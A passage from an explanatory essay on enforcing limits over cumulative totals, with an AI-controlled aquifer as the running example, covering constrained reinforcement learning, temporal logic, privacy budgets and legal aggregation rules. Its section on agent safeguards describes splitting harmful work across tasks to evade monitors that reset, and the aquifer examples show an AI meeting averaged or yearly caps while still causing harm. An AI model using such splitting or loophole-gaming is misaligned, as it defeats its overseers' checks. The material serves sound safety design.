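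*Saute RL* (2022), a reinforcement learning method, stores the remaining budget $B - z$ instead. Its costs are never negative, so once the remaining budget falls below zero, it stays there. Ending a run within budget is therefore equivalent to staying within budget at every step.

Totals need more care when some steps earn credit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the aquifer's pumps can now switch to any rate at once. A full aquifer can lose 600 units before salt enters, so an operator might cap the total of pumping minus recharge at 600. If the AI pumps 6 units a day for 100 days, it earns a credit of 200. If it then pumps 10 a day for 301 days, the total is only 402, but the stock is down to 398. The credit was worthless because the aquifer was already full and the unused water overflowed. The total therefore needs a floor:

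$$z_t = \max(0,\; z_{t-1} + p_t - 8), \qquad z_t \le 600.$$

With the floor, $z$ is exactly the amount of water missing from a full aquifer.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) extends the method to random costs, with a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. The AI may take an action only if the action's highest possible cost fits within the remaining budget. This rule can lead to a dead end, where every action might break the limit, unless an action with zero cost is always available. If the pumps can slow down only gradually, the AI has no such action, so it must keep the total at or below 581 while pumping at full rate.

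They also prove that an AI that ignores the running total can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses it. Suppose an operation adds either 0 or 10 units to the total at random, and the limit is 10. An AI that knows the total can repeat the operation whenever the first run added nothing, but one that doesn't know it can never risk a second run.

### What the extra state costs

Adding a total to a model can multiply the number of states by the number of values the total can take. A yearly total of up to 2,920 units, counted in tenths of a unit, has 29,201 possible values, so adding it takes the aquifer model from about a million states to about 30 billion. The model must also track the day of the year to reset the total on 1 January, which raises the number of states to nearly 11 trillion.

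Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under such a limit is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. This is because the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. With two limits, finding any policy that respects both is NP-hard.

Their method is efficient when the costs have few digits, so rounding helps. Their main approximation rounds costs down, which preserves the reward but can exceed the budget slightly, so for a safety limit the costs should be rounded up instead. Counting each day's pumping in whole units, rounded up, cuts the 29,201 values to 2,921, although a day at 7.1 units then counts as 8.

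Some totals add no states because they can be calculated from a quantity already in the model. The missing water, for example, is 1,000 minus the stock. It's worth looking for such a quantity before adding a new one. The number of states matters mainly to planners and verifiers that list them. A proof by invariant doesn't list states, and a deployed monitor needs to store only one number for a simple total.

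### Limits on total time

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on runs. The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as $\mathbf G$ (always), $\mathbf F$ (eventually) and $\mathbf U$ (until) to ordinary logic, so $\mathbf G(s \ge 400)$ means that the stock never falls below 400. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time intervals, so $\mathbf G_{[0,90]}(s \ge 400)$ limits the same requirement to 90 days.

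Neither has an operator for adding up time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one to STL. The formula $\mathbf C_I^{\tau}\varphi$ is true if the condition $\varphi$ holds for at least $\tau$ time steps in total, consecutive or not, within the interval $I$.

Their main example comes from IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small power sources such as solar panels to the grid. In any one-minute window, such a source may push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total. Two 0.9-millisecond spikes 20 seconds apart would break this limit, although either one alone would comply.

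With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps and 1.6 milliseconds is 16 of them. The operator can only set a minimum, so Chen and colleagues require the voltage $v$ to be below 1.7 for the rest of the minute:

$$\mathbf G\;\mathbf C_{[0,600000]}^{600000-16}\,(v<1.7).$$

Because of the $\mathbf G$, this must be true of the minute that starts at every step, so the window slides.

Small errors in such a formula change the limit. The interval from 0 to 600,000 includes both ends, so it has 600,001 steps and the formula actually permits 17 steps at or above 1.7. Elsewhere the paper gives the limit as 16 milliseconds, and the formulas for its experiment have windows of 60,000 steps, which last only six seconds. These are probably misprints, but they show why a reviewer should test a specification on runs just inside and just outside the intended limit.

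The operator also measures time but not severity, so a step at 1.71 counts as much as one at 1.99. To compensate, the standard also limits the voltage to 3 milliseconds above 1.4 and 16 milliseconds above 1.3 in any minute, and never allows it to exceed 2. None of these limits adds up harm from one minute to the next. A source that spends the full 1.6 milliseconds allowed above 1.7 every minute will spend 14 minutes a year above that level, which matters if the damage to equipment is permanent.

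Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a run while it happens. In a simulated minute with two short circuits at the start, it detected the violation after 0.072 seconds. It can confirm compliance only near the end of the minute, because a few remaining milliseconds are enough to break the limit. Their second case is an artificial pancreas that should let blood glucose exceed 180 mg/dL for at most a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. In one simulated day, glucose was high for spells of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Each spell was well under the limit, but the third brought the total to 380 minutes. The monitor checks individual runs and can't prove that any other run will comply.

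They write that they know of no other temporal logic that can express cumulative time. But *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (Madnani, Krishna and Pandya, 2015) had already defined an operator that counts how often a condition holds within an interval, and with fixed time steps that amounts to adding up time. Even plain STL could express the voltage limit by forbidding each of the roughly $5 \times 10^{83}$ possible sets of 17 steps in a minute. The new cumulative-time operator is useful mainly because it lets people write and read such a limit.

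### What averages, discounts and expectations let through

Many specifications limit an average, a discounted sum or an expected total instead of a plain total. Each pumping schedule below meets a plausible limit on the aquifer but still lets salt in. "Overdraft" means the total pumped in excess of recharge.

| Limit | Schedule that meets it | Salt enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average since the start never above 8 | 6 a day for 301 days, then 10 for 301 | Day 602 |
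| Long-run average of at most 8 | 10 a day for 301 days, then 8 forever | Day 301 |
| Overdraft of at most 250, discounted by 1% a day | 10 a day forever | Day 301 |
| Expected overdraft of at most 600 over 500 days | A coin toss on day 1 decides between 10 a day and 8 | Day 301, in half of runs |

If a limit applies to the average since the start, the longer the AI behaves well, the more it can misbehave later without breaking the limit. *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a system whose share of correct outputs must never fall below 95%. After a million correct outputs, such a system could produce 52,631 wrong ones in a row and still meet that requirement.

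A long-run average is the value the average approaches as the run continues forever. As Boker and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on any finite part of the run, so a disaster that ends doesn't change it, however large the disaster is. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, a limit on a long-run average is a liveness property. Such a limit may suit a recurring expense, but not a harm that nobody can undo.

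A discount of 1% a day multiplies a harm $t$ days ahead by $0.99^t$. Harm on day 301 counts at 4.9% of its size, and harm on day 1,000 at 0.004%. An overdraft of 2 units a day, continued forever, has a discounted total of only 200, so a cap of 250 on that total never stops it.

*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced a form of discounting for temporal logic that grades how soon a system does what it should. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (Nakagawa and Hasuo, 2014) describes a discounted "always" whose value is $1-\lambda^i$ if the first violation comes at step $i$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, pumping 10 units a day scores 0.951 and passes a threshold of 0.95. Nothing that happens after a certain time, called the event horizon, can change the verdict. A verifier can therefore ignore the far future, which makes verification practical but makes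 the method unsuitable for delayed harm.

Reinforcement-learning methods may discount safety costs as well. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) allows any safety discount factor above 0 and up to 1. A developer who cares as much about late harm as early harm should set it to 1.

Limits in expectation, which cap the average total over all runs, are standard in constrained Markov decision processes, the usual model for reinforcement learning with safety limits. In the coin-toss example, the expected overdraft is only 500, but half the runs empty the aquifer. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also meet such a cap and still take isolated unsafe actions. To address this, it calculates a separate limit for each action from the budget and time remaining.

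*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) lists two stricter kinds of limit. With $D$ for a run's total, they are

$$P(D > B) \le \alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E[\max(0,\,D-B)] \le \beta.$$

The first limits how often runs exceed the budget but not by how much. The second limits the expected excess, so it still allows a very large excess if that excess is rare enough. With a budget of 600, the coin toss has a 50% chance of exceeding the budget and an expected excess of 200.

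McMahan and Zhu require their limit to hold with probability 1, which rules out the coin toss. They prove that the best policy under a limit that holds only in expectation can exceed theirs by any amount, and that tightening that limit until the policy complies with theirs can sacrifice almost all of the reward. However, if every action might cause arbitrarily large harm, the operator has to accept a small probability of failure.

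### Which accumulative logics a verifier can decide

One could write totals and averages directly into temporal logic by adding conditions such as $\mathrm{Sum}(v) \ge c$ or $\mathrm{Avg}(v) \ge c$, where the sum and average run from the start to the present. Boker and colleagues prove that adding either to LTL makes model checking undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every system and formula. Their proof uses counter machines, simple programs that add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line depending on whether a counter is zero.

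1. No algorithm can decide, for every machine with two counters, whether it eventually halts.
2. Given such a machine, one can build a finite system with one state or a few for each program line. Two running totals play the part of the counters. At a jump, the system may go either way, whatever the totals are.
3. A formula with sums can pick out the one run in which every jump matches the totals, and state that this run never halts.
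4. An algorithm that could check every such formula would therefore solve the halting problem.

Some useful fragments remain decidable. One allows statements about what is true at every reachable point, at some reachable point, or one step ahead. It covers the most common kind of safety limit, such as "on every run, the total energy is always at least zero and the average success rate at least 95%". A verifier translates the question into arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, using variables that count how often a run takes each transition. This takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. LTL with long-run averages is also decidable, but no finite disaster changes these averages.

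*Counting CTL* (2012) adds counting to a logic of branching futures and shows that allowing subtraction between counts makes model checking undecidable for some versions of the logic. Decker, Habermehl and colleagues (2017) make model checking decidable for counting logics by restricting the system so that each state lies on at most one simple loop. Pumps on a fixed weekly timetable fit this restriction, but an AI that chooses a rate each day generally doesn't. Zimmermann (2015), in *Parameterized Linear Temporal Logics Meet Costs*, replaces time limits with cost limits, as in "the leak stops before $x$ more units escape", and shows that checking such requirements is no harder than checking LTL requirements.

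Verifying a fixed cap is still possible, because the undecidability proof needs totals that can grow without bound. If costs are never negative, the model can stop counting once the total passes $B$, since the violation is then permanent. If there are credits, a floor like the aquifer's keeps the total bounded from below. If the model also records costs in fixed units, the total has finitely many values, and ordinary LTL tools can handle it.

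### Calendar years and sliding windows

Permits often cap the total pumped per calendar year. The aquifer regains 2,920 units in 365 days, so an annual cap of 2,920 looks sustainable. Suppose the AI pumps as follows.

| Period | Pumping per day | Total pumped | Stock at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1, first 183 days | 6 | 1,098 | 1,000 |
| Year 1, last 182 days | 10 | 1,820 | 636 |
| Year 2, first 182 days | 10 | 1,820 | 272 |
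| Year 2, last 183 days | 6 | 1,098 | 638 |

Each year's total is 2,918, so both years comply, but salt enters on day 119 of the second year. The AI took 3,640 units over 364 days that spanned New Year, so the units counted toward two annual caps. The water the AI left in the ground during the first half-year overflowed. If the second year had repeated the first year's order, the stock would have recovered before each heavy period and never dropped below 636.

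A sliding window applies the cap to every 365 consecutive days. On day 366, pumping 10 units would bring the total for the last 365 days to 2,922, so the check allows at most 8. After that it allows only 6 a day until day 548, and the stock never falls below 636.

With a recharge of exactly 8 and a full aquifer at the start, this window keeps the salt out forever. The days since the aquifer was last full divide into complete blocks of 365 days, with $r$ days left over. In each complete block, the AI takes no more than the recharge replaces. Over the remaining $r$ days, the net loss is at most $2r$ because of the maximum pumping rate, and at most $2920-8r$ because of the cap. The smaller of these bounds is largest at $r = 292$, where both are 584, so the stock never falls below 416.

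A limit over a sliding window takes more memory to track than a limit over a calendar year. Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints*, study predictive controllers that limit the average over any $T$ steps, for example to stop a motor overheating. The controller has to keep the last $T-1$ values as extra state. For the aquifer, that means 364 daily amounts. Any computer can store them, but if they are recorded in tenths of a unit, they have about $4 \times 10^{729}$ possible combinations, far too many for a verifier that lists states.

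The operator can track fewer numbers by adding up pumping in five-day blocks and applying the cap to every 74 consecutive blocks. Any 365-day period fits inside 74 blocks, so the original limit still holds, and the check needs only 73 past totals and the current one. However, the sustainable rate falls to 7.89 units a day, because the cap now covers 370 days.

A sliding window can still miss harm. In the aquifer that starts at 500 units, pumping at full rate lets in salt when the AI has taken only 510 of the 2,920 units it is allowed. If recharge falls to 7 units a day, pumping 8 a day complies in every window, but the stock drops by 1 unit a day and salt enters on day 601. If someone sets the cap slightly too high, at 3,000 units, the aquifer can lose 80 units a year and reach the salt limit in seven and a half years, even though pumping never exceeds the cap in any window.

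All windows share that last failure, because a window leaves out any harm older than its length. A window works for harm that heals within that time. Permanent harm needs a total that never resets, like a lifetime dose limit. For the aquifer, the best choice is a limit on the measured amount of water left, which catches all three failures. A cap on pumping is a substitute when nobody can measure that amount.

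## Keeping a running total across steps, sessions and users

A limit on total withdrawals works only if someone keeps the total correctly. Suppose the aquifer's operator caps the overdraft (pumping in excess of recharge) at 581 units, and the AI pumps 10 units a day, 2 more than the recharge. If the controller keeps the total in memory and loses it in a restart every 90 days, the total never passes 180, and salt enters on day 301. Or suppose two operators pump 5 units a day each, and each counts only its own pumping beyond half the recharge. When salt enters, each total is 301, little more than half the cap.

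Anyone who enforces a limit on a running total has to decide what to count, who keeps the count, when it resets and what happens when the limit is reached. Computer scientists have worked out these decisions in most detail for privacy, where the total measures how much a series of published results reveals about a person.

### How harmless answers reveal a database

A count of a street's residents by age group or by race reveals little on its own about any one of them. But each published count is an equation about the same unknown records, and with enough equations, only one set of records fits.

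The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of those sets and used a solver to search for individual records that reproduce every count. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one list of everyone's sex, age group, race and ethnicity fits the tables.

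They also calculated how far any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the maximum difference was zero, so the reconstruction must match the Bureau's confidential file. Without two of the tables, which only count people by race, this was true of 65% of blocks and 82.9 million people. Adding those two tables therefore determined the records of another 14.3 million people.

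Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables. The uniqueness calculation answers this objection for the 70% of blocks, but it still partly holds for the others. Nationwide, up to 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong about race or ethnicity. The confidential file also differs from people's true answers, because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas to protect them. The swapping gave weak protection, since in the exactly reconstructed blocks an attacker could infer, with 95% accuracy, the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block.

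### Measuring and adding privacy loss

Differential privacy limits what answers reveal by adding random noise to them. Let $M$ be the procedure that produces a noisy answer, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible answers,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D')\in S).$$

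The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person's record can make any given answer at most 10.5% more likely, so an answer is weak evidence about that person. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau use the method, and the US standards agency NIST has published guidelines for judging claims about it.

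With two answers, the probability ratios multiply, so the exponents add. Under basic composition, $k$ answers with a loss of $\varepsilon$ each have a total loss of at most $k\varepsilon$, even if each question depends on earlier answers. For 100 answers at 0.1 each, the limit is 10. This allows a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the permitted total to a budget of money. Using more of the total on one answer makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others.

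Plain addition assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In practice, some answers make a person's presence in the data look likelier and others make it look less likely, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition takes advantage of this by allowing a small probability $\delta$ that the loss exceeds the bound. As Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, explains, the total then grows only with the square root of the number of answers, at least while each loss is small. A standard version of the bound is

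$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

The first term covers chance variation around the average loss, and the second covers the average itself. For 100 queries at 0.1 each and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, the terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total is about 5.9 instead of the 10 given by simple addition.

The 100 answers reveal the same amount under either formula, but the advanced bound estimates it more accurately. This matters because a loose estimate uses up the budget early. A budget of 10 permits 100 of these queries by plain addition and 241 by the advanced formula. For fewer than 29 queries at these settings, however, plain addition gives the lower estimate of privacy loss. Dwork also argues for accurate bounds in *Differential privacy*, because loose ones waste much of the data's usefulness in systems that answer many queries.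 *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) tightened the advanced bound further.

### Renewed budgets and separate budgets

The aquifer's total can return to zero once it refills, but renewing a privacy budget doesn't undo what earlier answers revealed. If a data holder permits a privacy loss of 1 per week and resets the budget every Monday for the same records, the bound on the total loss after a year is 52. If the holder instead gives each week's new data its own budget, the loss on any one week's data stays at or below 1, but a fact that stays the same all year, such as a home address, could still leak in all 52 weeks.

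Separate budgets cause a similar problem. If two hospitals treat the same patient and each permits a privacy loss of 1, the total loss can reach 2 when someone sees both sets of answers, but each hospital counts only the loss from its own.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a draft web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. Under the standard, the browser keeps the count on the user's device, with a separate budget for the data from each period, such as a week. It deducts from a period's budget only if the user saw a relevant advertisement in that period, and it does so before sending an encrypted report. If the budget is too low, the browser leaves out that period's data, and the advertiser may receive an empty report.

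Originally, each advertiser's own budget was the main protection. If advertisers pool their reports, the privacy losses add up. Tholoniat and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail even without pooling. One advertiser's results may influence which advertisements people see next, which carries information into another advertiser's data. Adding a shared cap to the separate budgets also leaks information, because whether the cap has run out depends on what the other advertisers found. In both cases, the excess loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

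They base the privacy guarantee on one budget shared by all advertisers. A single party could then use it up and leave honest advertisers with empty reports. To prevent this, their system gives each site a quota and limits how many new sites can draw on the budget after a single user action, such as a click. Before each report, the browser checks the shared budget and the quotas together and subtracts from all of them or none. The draft standard has adopted this design.

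The aquifer's two operators also need a shared total to keep the salt out and a quota for each operator to stop the other from taking all the spare water. The controller has to subtract each withdrawal from the remaining balance before the pumps start. Otherwise it could approve two requests that arrive together against the same balance.

### Agent safeguards that forget between tasks

AI agents increasingly work through long queues of tasks without supervision. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Does Not Compose* that every conventional safeguard they know of clears its record of risk when a task ends. Harmful work split across several tasks can therefore pass every check on individual requests.

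A risk score that fades gradually is only a little better. Suppose a suspicious event sets the score to 0.8, each later task without new evidence multiplies it by 0.7, and the safeguard blocks risky actions while the score is at least 0.5. After one such task the score is 0.56, and after two it is 0.39, so the block ends. The wait is two tasks however long the run is, so the number of openings for harm grows in proportion to the length of the run, with no fixed upper limit.

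Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, a system in which the score stops fading once a fixed rule detects a specific violation, such as tampering with the agent's stored memory. They compared the three treatments of the score on the same 200 attack episodes for each waiting time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Risk score | One quiet task | Two quiet tasks | Four quiet tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
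| Reset after each task | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Fades by 30% per task | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Kept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The kept score isn't a running total, though. It records the worst evidence so far, so a hundred faint warnings count for no more than one. The total comes from a separate counter of irreversible actions that break a written rule or occur alongside evidence of an attack. The agent has to stop when this counter reaches a budget $B$. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most

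$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{q},$$

however long the agent runs. Here $m$ is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one round of work, and $q$ is the minimum probability that a checker catches a round containing an unauthorised action that the written rules allow. The proof treats the two kinds of action separately:

1. At the last reading before the agent stops, the counter is at most $B-1$. At most $m$ more actions can happen before the next reading, so at most $B+m-1$ actions break the written rules.
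2. Each round with an unauthorised action that the rules allow has at least probability $q$ of being the last. The expected number of such rounds is at most $1/q$, with at most $m$ actions in each.

With $B=3$, $m=2$ and $q=0.5$, the bound is 8 actions. If the checker catches only 1% of such rounds, it is 204.

The bound rests on three assumptions. The first is that every irreversible action passes through one gate that limits how many can happen per round. The second is that nothing lowers the counter, including a restart or a restored backup. The third is that the checker's detection rate never falls below $q$, whatever has happened before. Engineers can build the first two into the system, but the third depends on a model's behaviour. In tests with attacks that adapted to the defence, the system countered at least 51% of attempts in every variant, or 39% when the checker was the same model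 as the agent. Wu and colleagues caution that these figures don't directly estimate $q$.

Even if all three assumptions are true, the bound limits the number of actions, not their size, so a bank transfer counts once whatever the amount. It also leaves out authorised actions such as the aquifer AI's pumping, which would need a separate total.

In a broader test with 1,000 attack episodes, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and at least 88.4% of the time against simpler safeguards. This result mostly confirms that LoopHarness's parts work as designed, because each of the five attack types targeted one part. On tasks that the researchers had not used for tuning, the gap was much smaller, at 0% versus 6.2%.

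### Judging a whole run

Some harms have no unit that a counter can add up. For these, an operator can instead have an AI model read the whole run and judge whether it was safe. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this on 1,000 synthetic runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. In some runs, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People checked every label. The table gives the results for four of the stronger models. The third column is calculated from the published precision and recall, which F1 combines into one score.

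| Model | Unsafe runs found | Safe runs wrongly flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 73.8% | 23% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 18% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 88.9% | 61% | 71.1% |

Newer models have since outperformed these, but the false alarms illustrate a practical problem. If one real run in a thousand were unsafe and GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rates as on the benchmark, it would raise about 400 alarms per thousand runs, and about one of them would be correct. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because the benchmark pairs safe runs with similar unsafe ones, which makes them harder to tell apart than runs in ordinary work.

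Judging a run after it has finished also comes too late to prevent harm. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 models read 1,139 runs turn by turn and decide when to stop the agent. Every run leads to harm, and labels mark the first warning sign and the turn at which the harm becomes irreversible. A stop is perfect if it falls between those two points and the model identifies the right type of risk. GPT-4o, an older model, did best, with perfect stops in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped 46.6% of runs before any warning sign and only 0.44% too late.

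Many of the early stops were reactions to words such as "transfer" or "knife". When the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, 115 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's early stops shifted into the right window.

After an alarm, someone has to find out what went wrong, and models are worse at this than at raising the alarm. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which nobody attacks the agent and any failure comes from the agent itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at detecting unsafe runs but 36 at finding the risky step and naming the exact type of failure.

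Carrying information forward from step to step seems to help with early warning. In *TRACES*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to update a risk estimate after each step, using the internal activations of a language model that reads the run as it unfolds. On ATBench runs, its best score for separating unsafe from safe runs before they finished was 82, against 63 for the best existing method, where 50 is chance. But each test item in all of these benchmarks is a single run, so good scores would not show that a monitor can catch harm that builds up over hundreds of sessions.

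### The price of keeping count

A count that never resets can lock out legitimate users. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing its risk score. After an attack designed only to trigger the permanent block, the agent completed none of its test episodes in full. Wu and colleagues recommend that an authorised person clear the block for a specific purpose, instead of letting it expire. This requires staff who respond quickly, because users stay locked out until the block is cleared.

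Reducing a service is better than stopping it, if the reduced service is safe. When the aquifer's total allowance runs out, the controller should slow the pumps to 8 units a day, so the farms still get water. A privacy budget has no safe reduced service, because any further informative answer adds to the privacy loss.

Keeping a total across sessions also means storing data about people. A numerical limit requires only one number per person, which the operator can keep after deleting the requests it was calculated from, or leave on the user's device as the browser does. A model that judges a user's whole history requires the text itself. A hundred runs of the average length in ATBench total about 395,000 tokens (word fragments), much of which could be private.

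A total for each account also misses people who split their activity between accounts. To catch them, the operator has to link accounts to real identities, which means collecting more data about every user, most of whom never come near the limit. Financial regulators face the same trade-off when they require banks to add transactions together.

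## Deciding which separate steps count as one

US banks must report any cash deposit of more than $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid the report can make two deposits of $6,000. Any threshold gives people a reason to split what they do into smaller steps, so whoever sets one also needs an *aggregation rule* to determine which steps to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. Banking, environmental, competition and tax law all have such rules. AI law now needs them too, to determine how much computing went into a model.

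### Salami tactics

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy, describes a child whose parents have forbidden going into the water. The child dangles both feet from the bank, then stands up in the shallows, then wades a little. Each move differs so little from what the parents have just allowed that they don't object, and soon the child is swimming. Schelling argues that countries can get around each other's threats in the same way:

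1. A threat of war is believable only against a serious violation. No country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border.
2. So there is a level of violation below which the threat doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is.
3. A rival can test it with a small intrusion and call the intrusion an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody resists, the intrusion becomes a precedent and the next one starts from there.
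4. If violations can grow by small degrees, with no sharp line between minor and major, no single step ever justifies the threatened response.

The name "salami tactics" goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have sliced away his rivals' parties piece by piece. *Salami Tactics* (2021) models the defender's choice. The defender should accept a loss if retaliating would do it more harm than losing the present and future influence that retaliation would save. Suppose the harm from retaliating is 10 and each slice is worth 3. No single slice is worth fighting over, but a defender who gives up ten of them loses 30. A defender who expects to lose this slice and three more has 12 at stake and should retaliate now, so the aggressor has good reason to present every slice as the last.

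Foresight doesn't always prevent cumulative harm. In a model by Fearon, both states know that their territory today determines their chances in a war tomorrow. The only equilibrium still looks like salami tactics. Both sides lose something by fighting, so one side can keep each demand small enough that the other prefers to give in.

The US annexation of Florida is one of the cases in *Salami Tactics*. In 1810, American settlers seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge and declared a republic, and President Madison annexed the area the following month. US troops took Mobile in 1813. In 1818, Andrew Jackson captured St. Marks and Pensacola during a campaign against the Seminoles. Spain, busy with war in Europe and revolts in its colonies, protested but never went to war over Florida. In 1819 it signed a treaty giving up the rest.

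Schelling's remedy is to be unpredictable. If a country can't respond to every small violation, it may help to have a reputation for sometimes overreacting, or to set an occasional random booby trap. The equivalent for an AI system is a random audit. If a reviewer examines a random 2% of all small actions and looks at the full history behind each one, someone who splits a large action in two has a 4% chance of facing a review, and someone who splits it into 60 pieces has a 70% chance. Such uncertainty may also explain why salami tactics sometimes fail, as in Cuba, where Schelling thinks the Soviet Union misjudged how much the United States would tolerate.

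*Salami Tactics* recommends leaving the decision to escalate with the aggressor, because once the aggressor has taken a piece of territory, the defender has to start a fight to get it back. For the aquifer, this means the AI should need permission before it opens another well. Otherwise the operator would have to close a well that farms already rely on.

### Cash deposits

Under the US cash rule, a bank must add together all the cash deposits it knows were made by or for one person in a single business day. Two deposits of $6,000 on Monday trigger a report, but one on Monday and one on Tuesday do not.

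Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making *structuring* a crime. Structuring means splitting a transaction to avoid the report, whether over one day or several. Prosecutors have to prove that the person split the transaction for that purpose.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court decided what prosecutors must prove to convict someone of structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large, so he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each from several local banks. A jury convicted him, but the Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four because the government hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. Prosecutors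 now have to show only that someone knew about the reports and split the transactions to avoid them.

This made structuring much easier to prove, and the tax authority, the IRS, began seizing money from people who had earned it lawfully. Under civil forfeiture, it could take the money without charging anyone with a crime. In *Seize First, Question Later*, the Institute for Justice (2015) counted more than $242 million in IRS seizures for suspected structuring from 2005 to 2012. Carole Hinders, who ran a small restaurant in Iowa, lost almost $33,000 in 2013. She had kept her deposits small because her mother had told her it saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined a sample of 278 of these investigations and found that 91% involved money from lawful sources.

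The IRS restricted such seizures in 2014, and Congress wrote the limits into law in 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from a crime or the owner split the deposits to hide some other crime. The owner can also demand a court hearing within 30 days. Structuring lawful money is still an offence, but that alone no longer lets the IRS seize the money before investigating further.

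### Roads, peat bogs and gas wells

EU law requires an environmental assessment before the authorities approve a project likely to have significant effects. For many kinds of project, governments may set size thresholds. Ireland exempted peat extraction on areas under 50 hectares. By the time the European Court of Justice ruled on this in *Commission v Ireland* in 1999, no Irish peat project had undergone an assessment, although machines were steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court held that a government may not set thresholds by size alone if this exempts a whole class of projects whose combined effects are likely to be significant.

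Madrid rebuilt its M-30 ring road as a series of separate projects, most of them without an assessment. In *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008), the Court ruled that developers can't avoid the directive by splitting a project, and it left the Spanish court to decide whether the parts needed assessing together. The ruling didn't require proof that the city had split the work to avoid the directive.

The projects needn't have the same owner either. In *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen* (2015), about an exploratory gas well in Austria, the Court held that the authorities must consider the well's effects together with those of other projects, even if those projects are of a different kind or in other municipalities.

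This approach comes closest to capturing the total harm, which is what matters. It is also demanding, because the authority has to know about every other project in the area and judge which effects combine. It can seem unfair to latecomers, since a small project may need an assessment only because of what others have already built.

### Serial acquisitions

Under a fixed rule in EU merger law, deals made between the same two parties within two years count as a single merger on the date of the last one. This stops a buyer from taking over a company in pieces that are each too small to need approval.

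It doesn't cover a buyer who acquires many small companies from different owners. US filing rules have a similar gap, since they add up a buyer's acquisitions from one seller but not across sellers. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of five large technology companies and found 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that had not gone through the usual premerger notification.

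The US antitrust agencies took a broader approach in their 2023 merger guidelines, under which they may examine a whole series of acquisitions if one deal is part of a pattern. The same year, the FTC sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, alleging that it had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and raised prices. In 2024, a judge allowed the case against the company to continue but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had created it. Because such cases come after the deals have closed, the government has to break up a working company, which puts it in the same position as a country trying to recover lost territory.

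### Step transactions in tax law

US courts sometimes tax several formally separate steps as one transaction. They have three tests for this, known together as the step transaction doctrine.

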